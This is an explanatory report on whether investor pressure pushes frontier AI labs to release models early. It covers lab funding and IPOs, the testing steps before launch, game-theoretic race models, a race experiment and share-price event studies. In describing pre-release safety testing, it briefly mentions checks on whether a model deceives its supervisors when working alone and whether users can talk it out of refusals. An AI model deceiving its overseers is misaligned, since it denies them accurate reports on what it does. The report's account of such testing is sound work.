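# Investor Pressure and the Timing of AI Model Releases

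## How frontier labs are funded and how a model reaches release

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and xAI and Meta compete with them. Each company releases a new model every few months, making it available to everyone or only to chosen customers. The lab largely chooses the date of a release, or launch, and a lot of money depends on the timing. A strong model can win customers, make a rival look slow and raise the price investors will pay for a share of the company, but a model released too early can work badly for users or give dangerous help to people who would misuse it.

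The worry that investors influence release dates is fairly new. *The real reason not to IPO* (Albergotti, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as former research laboratories that once worked without having to consider revenue models or Wall Street analysts. Anthropic held its IPO (initial public offering, the first sale of a company's shares to the public) in November 2026, and OpenAI plans one for 2027. Whether going public leads labs to release models earlier, and whether they do so before the models are ready, depends on what happens between training and release and on who can speed it up.

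### From training run to launch

Pretraining is usually the longest and most expensive stage. Many thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. The resulting model can continue almost any piece of writing but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Further training turns the model into a product. People, and increasingly other models, supply examples of good answers and grade the model's attempts. The lab also runs the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems, and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. This stage has no natural end. The lab saves snapshots, any of which it could release, and two more weeks of training would probably make the latest one a bit better.

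The lab then tests the model for quality and safety before release. To check quality, engineers run it on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), have colleagues use it for their daily work and often let a few customers try it. They look for ordinary faults such as invented facts, slow answers and tasks that the old model handled but the new one gets wrong. To check safety, testers measure whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, whether a determined user can talk it out of refusing, and whether it deceives its supervisors when it works alone. A lab's published safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what must be in place before release. If testers find such an ability, the lab has to build safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, and test those too.

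Some labs also give outside testers access to the model, such as the evaluation organisation METR or Britain's AI Security Institute. The lab reports the results and the known risks in a system card, a document that can be well over a hundred pages long.

The last requirement is enough computing capacity to run the model, however good it is. Every answer uses some, and a popular model needs an enormous amount from the first day. The lab could otherwise use the same chips to serve its current model or train the next one. Once the lab has found the capacity, the chief executive usually sets the release date, on the advice of the people who run research, product and safety.

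A lab in a hurry can cut much of the release process. It can settle for an earlier snapshot of the model, trim the customer trial from a month to a week, give outside testers only a few days, or publish the system card after the launch. Some time savings are harmless, such as using spare chips to run thousands of test questions at once. Other work can be shortened only so far, even with extra effort. In some safety trials, volunteers without scientific training attempt laboratory procedures with the model's help, and the trial takes as long as the volunteers need. When a test reveals a serious fault, the lab has to retrain the model and test it again, and it can't know in advance how many rounds it will need. If this work isn't finished by the planned release date, the lab must either wait or launch without completing it.

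Computing capacity is even harder to expand quickly, because data centres take a long time to build. A lab can work around a shortage by capping each customer's use, charging more, or staging the release so that a small group gets the model before others. A staged release looks much the same to outsiders whether the lab is being careful or is short of chips.

The stages also overlap. Testers often start on early snapshots while training continues, so a launch soon after the final snapshot can still follow months of testing. But the model they tested may differ from the one released to the public.

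### Ready for whom?

A model is ready for release when it has passed the quality and safety checks its maker set. It is ready for users if it works and helps them, and it has safety readiness if the lab has tested for dangers and contained the ones it found.

A model's quality as a product is separate from its safety. A programming assistant that loses its place in long files is a poor product but harmless. A model that writes excellent code but will also explain how to make a pathogen to anyone who phrases the request cleverly is dangerous, even though nearly all of its users will be pleased with it.

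The market also corrects the two kinds of failure at very different speeds. Users notice a bad product within days, complain and leave, and the lab can often repair it within weeks. A gap in the safety tests may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it, and until then it does the lab no harm. So a lab that cares only about sales has a decent reason to get the product right, but a much weaker one to finish the safety work. The definition of readiness also leaves the checks to the model's maker, so a lab can reach readiness sooner by setting less demanding ones.

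### Who pays

Revenue from customers does not yet cover the cost of competing at the frontier. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, put Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported a private funding round of $65 billion in late May, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds of the November listing at $81.3 billion. Across the two, investors supplied about nine times the half-year's revenue.

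In a private funding round, a lab sells new shares to a small number of large investors at a negotiated price. The price implies a valuation for the whole company, which was $965 billion in Anthropic's May round. OpenAI still raises money this way. In September 2026 it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that by late October the valuation under discussion was $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading the round. Its sources called the round a bridge to an IPO. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reported the first large sum in early November. On December 1, EconoTimes reported that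 OpenAI was seeking no more than $20 billion in all, which it attributed to weak demand from investors.

Other labs belong to a listed parent company. Alphabet can fund Google DeepMind from its advertising revenue, and Meta funds its own models the same way. xAI belongs to SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, and SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. Even a rich parent may want outside money. Axios also noted that Google plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

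| Lab | Position in December 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private, with an IPO planned for 2027 | Private funding rounds and customers |
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 | Public shareholders, earlier private backers and customers |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet's profits and borrowing |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | SpaceX and its shareholders |
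| Meta | Listed | Mainly advertising |

The timing of investor pressure depends on how a lab is funded. A private lab faces the most pressure while it is raising a funding round. A listed company faces it through a share price that is updated every trading day and results it must publish every quarter. At Alphabet, a single model launch affects only a small part of what shareholders own, which should weaken the pressure.

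The direct cost of a lower valuation can be small for a large lab. If OpenAI sells $20 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion, it gives up roughly 1.6% of the company instead of 1.4%, a difference worth about $2 billion. The larger danger is that the lab fails to raise the full amount, or that the next investors take the lower valuation as a sign of decline. Investor perception, meaning what current and possible shareholders believe about a lab's position and prospects, matters mostly because it affects these two risks.

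### Who leans on the date

Pressure from rivals reaches the chief executive most directly. When a competitor publishes better test scores, the whole company knows within the hour. A lab that expects a rival to launch a model next week may want to release its own first, so that it does not look outdated when it comes out.

Customers put pressure on labs through sales staff, usage figures and contract renewals. In June 2026 Axios described some companies that were reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models, a particular risk for Anthropic because its lead depended on business customers. The obvious response is to release a better or cheaper model. But businesses that have built software on a model also have good reason to fear a faulty update, so customers do not always push for faster releases.

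Investors in a private lab can raise concerns through board seats and during funding negotiations. At a listed lab, the finance chief relays their questions to the rest of management. Dina reported that some investors were already worried about Anthropic's growth on its first day of trading, and that quarterly revenue growth had slowed to 47% in the third quarter from 144% in the second. Releasing a new model is one of the few ways management can try to raise that figure within a few months.

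This pressure may be weaker than it sounds. Axios expected most institutional investors to "effectively index" the big AI companies by holding all of them. Such an investor gains little when one lab beats another by a week, though Axios added that "momentum matters at the margins". Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. That gives its directors some justification for a delay that shareholders dislike, and Axios thought this legal status might lead some investors to value its shares lower.

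Anthropic's staff are also shareholders. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, counted about 1.8 billion stock options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards held by employees. At the IPO price of $83, these were worth close to $250 billion, and the company had some 5,300 employees. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the average stake at over $40 million. At that average, a 1% move in the share price changes an employee's wealth by about $400,000. These employees include the people who run the safety tests, write the system card and advise on the release date. Fore reported that the seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This weakens their personal motive but does not remove it, since a higher share price also means more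 to give.

Whether shareholders want an early launch depends on when they can sell. Someone who plans to hold shares for ten years has good reason to fear a disaster. After an IPO, lock-up agreements bar insiders from selling for a time. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) set out the timetable in the company's prospectus, the document it had to file before the IPO. Officers, current and former staff, and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Further batches can be sold from December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2, and another 1.7 billion shares follow shortly after the annual results. An employee who plans to sell in January would welcome an impressive launch just before then, and would have less at stake in any problems users discover in March.

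These pressures are hard to tell apart, partly because the same company can exert several of them. By Dina's figures, Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%. Both also supply it with computing capacity, sell its models to their own cloud customers, and train models that compete with it. The pressures also reinforce one another. A lab that loses customers to a rival will soon have trouble with investors, so a chief executive who rushes to beat that rival can also be protecting the share price, even if they honestly deny having thought about it.

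Rival launches, contract renewals, funding rounds and share-sale dates follow separate calendars, so if a lab's launches consistently matched only one of them, that would help show which pressure was driving its schedule. The pattern is harder to interpret at Anthropic because the company tied many of the later share sales to its results days, when investors are already paying the most attention.

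### Four questions for any launch

Labs now launch models and raise money so often that the two will regularly coincide by chance. A launch close to a funding round is therefore not enough to show that investors hurried a particular model's release. Readers can use four questions to tell stronger cases from weaker ones.

1. Did the date move? There has to be an earlier plan to compare with, such as an announcement, an internal schedule or a promise to a customer. Without one, "rushed" may only mean "fast".
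2. Who says why? A document from the time, or someone who was in the room, counts for more than an outsider's guess. Former employees may have grievances, and companies prefer flattering reasons: "we wanted more safety testing" sounds better than "we ran out of chips".
3. Did the lab leave a check unfinished? If every test was complete, an earlier date may mean only that people worked through the weekend. If one was not, it matters whether the gap concerned the product's quality or its dangers.
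4. Could a plainer cause explain it? New computing capacity may have arrived early, or further training may have gone better than planned. For a delay, a shortage of chips or an ordinary bug is often enough.

OpenAI's IPO delay shows why a company's stated reason for changing a date should be checked. In September, Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quoted the company's chief executive calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public", under a headline that ruled out the markets as the cause. Within weeks, OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors. The official account may still be right, since a company can have a good reason to wait even when the market is weak. Similarly, a moved launch date and a skipped test are enough to show that a lab hurried a model release, but attributing the hurry to investors requires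 evidence of motive, which usually only insiders have.

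## Economic models and a laboratory experiment on releasing too early

Economists use games to study races. A game is a simplified situation where each player picks an action and the payoffs depend on what everyone picked. Economists usually look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player would gain by being the only one to switch. They can use a game to work out whether a motive would be enough to change a launch date, and roughly how strong it would have to be, but not why a particular lab hurried a launch.

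### Two labs and four weeks of testing

Suppose two labs have each built a model and must either launch it now or test it for four more weeks. If one launches before the other, the faster lab earns 100 and the slower one 60. If they launch together, now or later, each earns 80. A launch now causes an expected harm (the average over good and bad outcomes) of 30, and the extra testing would cut this to 6. These numbers are invented.

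The result depends on how much of the harm each lab itself pays for, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. The table gives one lab's payoff in each situation. The last column adds a reward from investors, worth B, for launching before a funding round closes.

| What the two labs do | Lab bears a third of its harm | Lab bears all of its harm | Lab bears all of its harm and gains B by launching now |
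|---|---|---|---|
| It launches now, rival waits | 90 | 70 | 70 + B |
| Both launch now | 70 | 50 | 50 + B |
| Both wait | 78 | 74 | 74 |
| It waits, rival launches now | 58 | 54 | 54 |

A lab that bears a third of the harm it causes does better by launching now, whatever its rival does. It gets 90 instead of 78 if the rival waits, and 70 instead of 58 if the rival launches. So both labs launch now and get 70 each, although they would have got 78 if both had waited.

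When each lab bears all of its harm, both wait, because waiting is better by 4 in both comparisons (74 against 70, and 54 against 50). Any B above 4 is therefore enough to make both labs launch early again, and 4 is only 5% of the 80 each lab earns when they launch together. If B is between 4 and 24, the labs are also worse off than if both had waited, because 50 + B is less than 74.

Such a small reward is enough because competition from the rival already makes launching now worth 20 in revenue to a lab, while testing saves it 24 in harm. A lab with no rival, and the same revenue whenever it launched, would need a reward above 24 to skip the tests. Labs that bear less than five-sixths of the harm they cause launch early even without a reward, so investors change the launch date only for labs that would otherwise wait.

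### Why investors might reward a launch they see through

It is not obvious why investors would pay for an early launch if they know it will hurt the company later. The economist Jeremy Stein explained a similar puzzle about company earnings in his 1989 paper *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. In his model, a manager can raise this year's earnings by b, for instance by cutting maintenance or offering discounts to bring sales forward, but next year's earnings then fall by a larger amount, c(b). Investors see the reported earnings but not b, though they understand the manager's incentives. They use this year's earnings to judge how profitable the company will be in future.

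Suppose a company really earns 100, and investors expect every manager to add 10 by borrowing from next year's earnings. If the manager reports 110, investors subtract the 10 and value the company as one that earns 100. But if the manager honestly reports 100, they still subtract 10 and value the company as one that earns 90. The manager adds the 10 to avoid this markdown, and the shareholders pay for it the following year. The temptation grows when managers care more about today's share price, and when investors rely more on current earnings to predict later ones.

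Stein modelled earnings, not products, so applying this to AI launches is an inference. A lab that launches just before a funding round gains users and publicity sooner, but may later have to fix the product and may lose trust. If investors expect every lab to have something new to show then, a lab that waits can look as though it has fallen behind. A lab might therefore launch early even though investors know that launches tend to come before funding rounds.

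The comparison fits gaps in safety tests, which can stay hidden, better than it fits a model's quality as a product, which investors can check soon after launch. So if Stein's mechanism operates at AI labs, it should put more pressure on safety work than on the product.

### The preemption game

A real lab can launch on any day it likes. Economists study this kind of choice with a preemption game, in which each player gains by moving first but loses by moving too early. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, built one for two labs that start work at time 0. Each lab chooses a release time t and earns

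profit = e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

Here q(t) is the model's quality after development time t, and v(q) is the value of that quality to customers. Quality rises towards a ceiling, but more and more slowly. The lab's market share, s, is α if it launches first, 1 − α if it launches second and one half if both labs launch at the same time, where α is between one half and 1. The discount rate r measures impatience, and the factor e^(−rt) makes later profits worth less.

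A lab with no rival would wait until further development raised the model's value at a rate of exactly r. Call this date T₂. With a rival, waiting that long isn't safe. If both labs planned to launch on the same earlier day, either could go a moment sooner and raise its share from one half to α. The labs keep undercutting each other until the model is so unfinished that going first is no better than letting the rival go first and following at T₂. This happens at the date T₁, where

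α × e^(−rT₁) × v(q(T₁)) = (1 − α) × e^(−rT₂) × v(q(T₂))

The left side is the profit from leading and the right side the profit from following.

The public also suffers harm h(q) from a release, which Qi assumes is smaller for better models. The best date for society, T₃, is the one that maximises

e^(−rt) × [v(q(t))/2 − λ × h(q(t))]

where λ is the weight on harm. The first launch comes before T₃ for two reasons. The labs don't pay for the harm, and each is afraid of losing the larger market share.

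Qi worked through an example with q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt), v(q) = q and h(q) = (1 − q)². Qi set the speed of improvement, γ, to 1, r to 0.1, α to 0.7 and λ to 1. Time has no particular unit.

| Launch date | Time | Quality, as a share of the ceiling | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launch in the race (T₁) | 0.38 | 32% | −0.587 |
| Lab with no rival (T₂) | 2.40 | 91% | 0.702 |
| Best for society (T₃) | 2.64 | 93% | 0.705 |

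The welfare figures assume that both labs launch on the date shown. In this example, a lab that has no rival and ignores public harm launches at almost the best date for society, so nearly all of the loss comes from the race. This result assumes that further development always makes a model safer as well as better. If a more capable model is also more dangerous, extra months of training could increase the harm unless the lab spent some of them on safeguards.

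Qi's game doesn't include investors, but they could affect it through r or α. Impatient investors would raise r. With r at 0.5, even a lab with no rival launches at 1.10 instead of 2.40, and the first launch in the race moves from 0.38 to 0.20. Investors who favour whichever lab goes first would in effect raise α, and an α of 0.8 also moves the first launch to 0.20. Adding a third lab to the original example moves the first launch to 0.17.

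Two of Qi's conclusions do not follow from these formulas. The first is that both labs launch at T₁, which Qi connects to a cluster of four frontier releases in November 2025. In the example, each lab earns about 0.15 if both launch at T₁, but a lab that lets its rival go first and launches at 2.40 earns 0.21. One lab should therefore launch early and the other much later, instead of both launching together.

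The other is about a compulsory waiting period between declaring a model finished and releasing it, during which the lab can't improve the model. Qi argues that labs would respond by declaring unfinished models sooner, so the public would get worse ones. In the equations, though, the waiting period reduces the profits from leading and following by the same factor, which cancels out. So the labs would declare their models finished at the same time as before and release the same models later.

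The fixed market shares are a bigger problem for the comparison with real labs. In the example, the leader launches at 32% of the highest possible quality and keeps 70% of the market after a rival launches at 91%. Many customers would switch to a product that much better, and real labs replace their models every few months. The game probably exaggerates how much a lab gains by going first with a poor model.

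### When competition makes labs wait

In Qi's model, labs know exactly how much harm a release will do. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two labs that don't know whether their models are safe. Each lab can launch in the first of two periods, or test its model privately and decide in the second. Each model is unsafe with probability p. A safe model earns 1 per period for a lab with the whole market. An unsafe one costs the lab a liability L, and the lab withdraws it at the end of the period. If both labs launch in the first period, they split the market, and each has half the usual profit or liability. If only one launches then and its model proves safe, it keeps a market share k, which is more than half, when its rival enters later.

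On average, a first-period launch immediately earns E = (1 − p) − pL for a lab with the whole market. Suppose E is negative, so that launching early loses money at first, and suppose that testing catches every unsafe model. The labs would then earn the most between them if both waited. But going first also brings a later gain,

G = δ × m × (k − ½)

where δ is the importance of the second period relative to the first, and m is the probability that both models are safe. If ρ measures how closely the two models' risks are related, from 0 to 1, then m = (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p).

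If G is larger than the immediate loss, each lab launches early whatever it expects the other to do. If G is between half of the loss and all of it, each launches early only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this second case a race driven by fear of missing out. It arises because labs that launch together split the first-period loss, so each loses less than it would by launching early alone.

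For example, if p is 55%, L and δ are both 1, and ρ is one half, the immediate loss is 0.10. If the first lab would keep 90% of the market, G is 0.13 and both launch early. At 60%, G is 0.03 and both wait. At 70%, G is about 0.07 and the outcome depends on what each lab believes about the other. Investors could then bring both launches forward, without offering any money, by persuading each lab that its rival was about to launch.

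The opposite can happen when tests are poor and the labs' risks are closely related, with fewer labs launching early than would be best for their combined profits. Labs build their models in similar ways, so a serious fault in one lab's model suggests that its rival's may have it too. Each lab would therefore like the other to launch first, so that it can learn from the result. A lab can have a reason to wait even when the risks are unrelated, because its rival's model may fail and leave it the whole market.

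Choi and colleagues found that when L and δ both equal 1, the typical problem changes from launching too early to waiting too long as p rises from one half. When p is above about 73%, neither lab launches early, whether they compete or cooperate.

"Too long" here means too long for the labs' profits. If an unsafe AI model would do enormous harm, and the two periods matter about equally, the public is best off when neither lab launches early, even if the wait costs the labs money. The economic model also assumes that withdrawing a faulty product stops the harm. That is reasonable for an AI model that runs on the lab's own computers, but a lab can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

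### Slowing down together

Labs also watch each other over many releases and can respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, a fraction of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Although the firms choose development speeds rather than launch dates, the model bears on whether labs could hold back together, as several of their leaders proposed in September 2026.

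The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as an effective hazard H. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as profitable as it is under the changing risk. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate u and falls with its rival's capability at rate d.

- If H is below (1 − g)(u − d), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint from a level start is not.
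- If H is between that value and (1 − g)u, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- If H is above (1 − g)u, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

In the middle range, both firms would prefer restraint but can still get stuck in a race. In one of the paper's examples, u is 2, d is 1, g is one half and H is 0.9, between limits of 0.5 and 1. Two firms level with the safety threshold would each be worth 0.40 per unit of current profit if they both held back, and 0.345 if they both raced. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races gets 0.340, about 1.5% less than if it raced, which is enough to deter it from slowing down.

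Secrecy makes restraint harder. In another version of the game, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, so a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a lead before its rival notices. Within the middle range, the firms can sustain restraint only if this delay in detection is short enough.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a game between two firms in which a firm that stops developing can never restart. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster news usually helps, but when the firms only partly trust each other, it can also tempt each one to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

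### How much each incentive might matter

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to divide the incentive to race into parts. The model follows three labs through a period in which AI takes over more and more of AI research. A month of delay gives safety research longer to reduce the danger of catastrophe. Gan calculated how much of that danger an extra month must remove before a racing lab will accept the delay:

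hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The commercial prize for winning is a fraction π of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it.

With Gan's values, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. Another 0.50 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. If all three labs followed a common rule, only the 0.25 points from impatience would remain. The labs would take 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

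If the contest disappeared but each lab still ignored two-thirds of the danger it added, the probability would be 12%, so removing the contest first accounts for 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If the labs first started counting all the danger they added, removing the contest would then account for only 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%.

These figures are illustrations rather than measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The contest's contribution is whatever the other parts leave unexplained. If the probability of catastrophe in the race is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

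The discount rate matters just as much for a study of investors. Gan used 3% a year, which is very low for young companies whose backers expect large returns. At that rate, rivalry accounts for 94% of the gap between the racing hurdle and the common-rule hurdle. If the labs race just as fast, the same formula gives 72% at 12% a year and 36% at 24%. So some of what Gan attributes to rivalry could be due to impatience, including that of investors.

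### The AI race experiment

Real people don't always play the way an equilibrium predicts. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through the online research platform Prolific between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% were from South Africa.

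Each participant represented a company in a technology race against one other player. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

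Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The prize was so large that choosing Unsafe even once greatly raised a player's expected score. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, each finished with 59 points. A player who chose Unsafe just once would win outright with 110.4 points. In the harshest group, that player had a 10% risk of losing those points, so the expected score was about 99.

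The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players facing the 90% maximum to choose Safe more often than those facing 60%, but the two groups chose Unsafe almost equally often, 56.4% and 55.8% of the time, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. They also expected people's appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

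After seeing these early results, they added the group with a 10% maximum. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than the other two groups. The difference was only just statistically significant.

The findings about rivalry come from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest is that players tended to copy each other. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average race position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But the registered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout, gives a factor of only 1.3 (p = 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

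The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). That result is not significant without an adjustment for the player's first choice in the race (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, players who were further ahead instead tended to be more likely to choose Unsafe again. Across all situations combined, falling behind had no clear effect.

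Every group also had a rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made people less careful. Testing that would have required a group that raced against the clock instead of a rival. Setbacks in the experiment harmed no one outside the race, whereas harm to outsiders is the main concern about a real launch.

### From a game to a company

None of these studies includes investors as players, so their influence had to be added through the reward B in the worked example and the changes to r and α in Qi's game. These additions show that a modest reward could bring a launch forward under the right conditions. Whether a real lab faces those conditions depends on numbers that outsiders can't see, such as how much of the harm it expects to pay for and what it thinks an early launch is worth to its investors. In the worked example, a difference of 4 points determines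 whether the lab launches early, and nobody could estimate a real lab's payoffs that precisely.

A game that treats a company as a single player with one payoff also leaves out disagreements inside the company and who has the authority to stop a launch. For example, the chief executive may want to launch while the head of safety wants another month, and both may own shares that they can sell on different dates.

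In these games, rivalry alone can explain a hurried launch, but it can also make a lab wait if the lab is unsure of its model and would rather let another go first. Launch dates therefore need to be interpreted with caution.

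## What share prices and stock-market listing do to product launches

Investors can bring a launch forward only if they reward it. In the worked example, a small reward was enough to make both labs launch early, but the example assumed that investors would offer one. Share prices are the obvious place to check whether they do, because prices respond to news within minutes and a listed company's directors and staff all watch them.

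Researchers have little share-price data for the labs that matter most, because OpenAI's shares still don't trade on an exchange and Anthropic's have done so only since November 19, 2026. Most have therefore measured the shares of other companies, or the whole market. Investors have also had to turn to other companies. Advisor Perspectives (2025) quoted Tim Ghriskey, a portfolio strategist, in October about an upcoming OpenAI event. "We can't play OpenAI directly", he said, but any news about its products would help investors judge other companies.

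### How an event study works

An event study measures how a price moves around a dated event, compared with how it would probably have moved anyway. A researcher first chooses the date and a window of trading days around it, such as the launch day and the five days after. The next step is to work out from several months of earlier prices how the share normally moves with the market. This gives two numbers, the share's usual daily drift (a) and its sensitivity to the market (b):

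expected return = a + b × market return

The abnormal return is the part of the price change that general market movements do not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

For example, on January 20, 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as OpenAI's best. On January 27, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17% while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5% (Zhao 2025, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*). If a is close to zero and Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the market, so that b is 2, the expected return is −3% and the abnormal return is −17% − (−3%) = −14%. With b at 1, the abnormal return would be −15.5%. Nvidia made up roughly 7% of the index and caused most of its fall, so −14% if anything understates the abnormal loss.

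The choice of b hardly matters for a fall this big, but it matters a lot for an ordinary launch. If a share rises 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, the abnormal return is 1% with b at 1 and zero with b at 2. The measurement window also matters, because a researcher who stopped measuring three days after R1's release would have missed the crash.

Share prices move for many reasons, so researchers can rarely tell from one event whether launches affect them. They usually add up each event's daily abnormal returns over the window and average the totals across many events. They then divide the average by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, to get a t-statistic. If launches had no effect, a t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction would occur less than one time in twenty.

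Even a perfect measurement would be hard to interpret, because share prices respond only to surprises. Suppose a new model is worth 5% of a company's value, and investors are 90% sure that it will appear this week. The share price then already includes 4.5% for the model. A launch adds the remaining 0.5%, whereas news that there will be no model removes the 4.5%. A launch therefore raises the share price very little, but the company still has a strong reason not to disappoint investors.

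A large rise in the share price on launch day wouldn't show that investors want early launches either. The price might have risen just as much a month later for a better-tested model. The share-price incentive to launch early is the difference between those two rises, which none of the studies below measures directly.

### Shares that follow AI use

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, examined 29 launches by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers such as xAI, Mistral and Alibaba, all between March 2024 and March 2026. They measured weekly growth in AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. They then ranked companies on the US stock market by how closely their shares had followed that growth over the previous 13 weeks, and compared the top fifth with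 the bottom fifth. They did not look at the launching lab's own shares.

The table gives the average gap between the two groups over the launch day and the next five trading days, with t-statistics in brackets.

| What the researchers allowed for | 29 launches by the five main developers | 36 launches by others |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| The whole market's movement | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
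| Also company size and cheapness | 0.73% (1.37) | 0.43% (1.37) |
| Also profitability and investment | 0.75% (1.39) | 0.24% (0.71) |
| Also momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

About 0.4 points of the 1.73% in the first row would probably have come without a launch, because the top fifth also beat the bottom fifth by 0.34% a week in weeks when none of the five main developers launched a model. Once the researchers controlled for other factors as well as the market, no t-statistic reached 2. Borri and colleagues describe the response to the smaller developers' launches as more muted, but the two responses could easily be the same. The difference between 0.93% and 0.25% is only about 1.1 times its standard error, if the two sets of launches are independent.

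There are also fewer separate events than launches, because some launches happened close together. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and Google launched Gemini 1.5 Flash the next day, so the two events are measured with nearly the same share prices. Other news can also hide the effect of a launch. Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday, April 5, 2025, and the next six trading days included April 9, when the S&P 500 rose 9.5% after the US government suspended many of its new tariffs.

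The ranking makes the result hard to apply to labs. The companies most closely tied to AI use included AppLovin, which makes advertising software, and the travel company Expedia, while AMD, which makes AI chips, ranked near the bottom. A rise in the top group suggests that investors treat a frontier launch as news about the economy, but it is very indirect evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic would gain from a launch.

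### Rivals, suppliers and customers

Terada (2025), in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, examined the share prices of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft around OpenAI's main announcements. The release of ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on any of the five. Microsoft's shares also did not respond significantly when it invested in OpenAI, first $1 billion and later several billion more. The significant gains came when Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and Edge browser, and when Apple put it into the iPhone's software.

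This is some of the better evidence that investors reward a launch, since Microsoft and Apple were launching something themselves. But it covers only a handful of events, and Apple announced its use of ChatGPT alongside several of its own AI features. Investors also seem to have valued a new feature that would reach an enormous number of existing customers, so a lab without such a customer base might not get the same response.

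ChatGPT's release moved the share prices of likely users of AI but, on Terada's evidence, not those of OpenAI's biggest rivals or even its main backer. Borri and colleagues cite earlier work by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who found that companies whose work AI could do most easily gained about 5% relative to the least exposed after the release.

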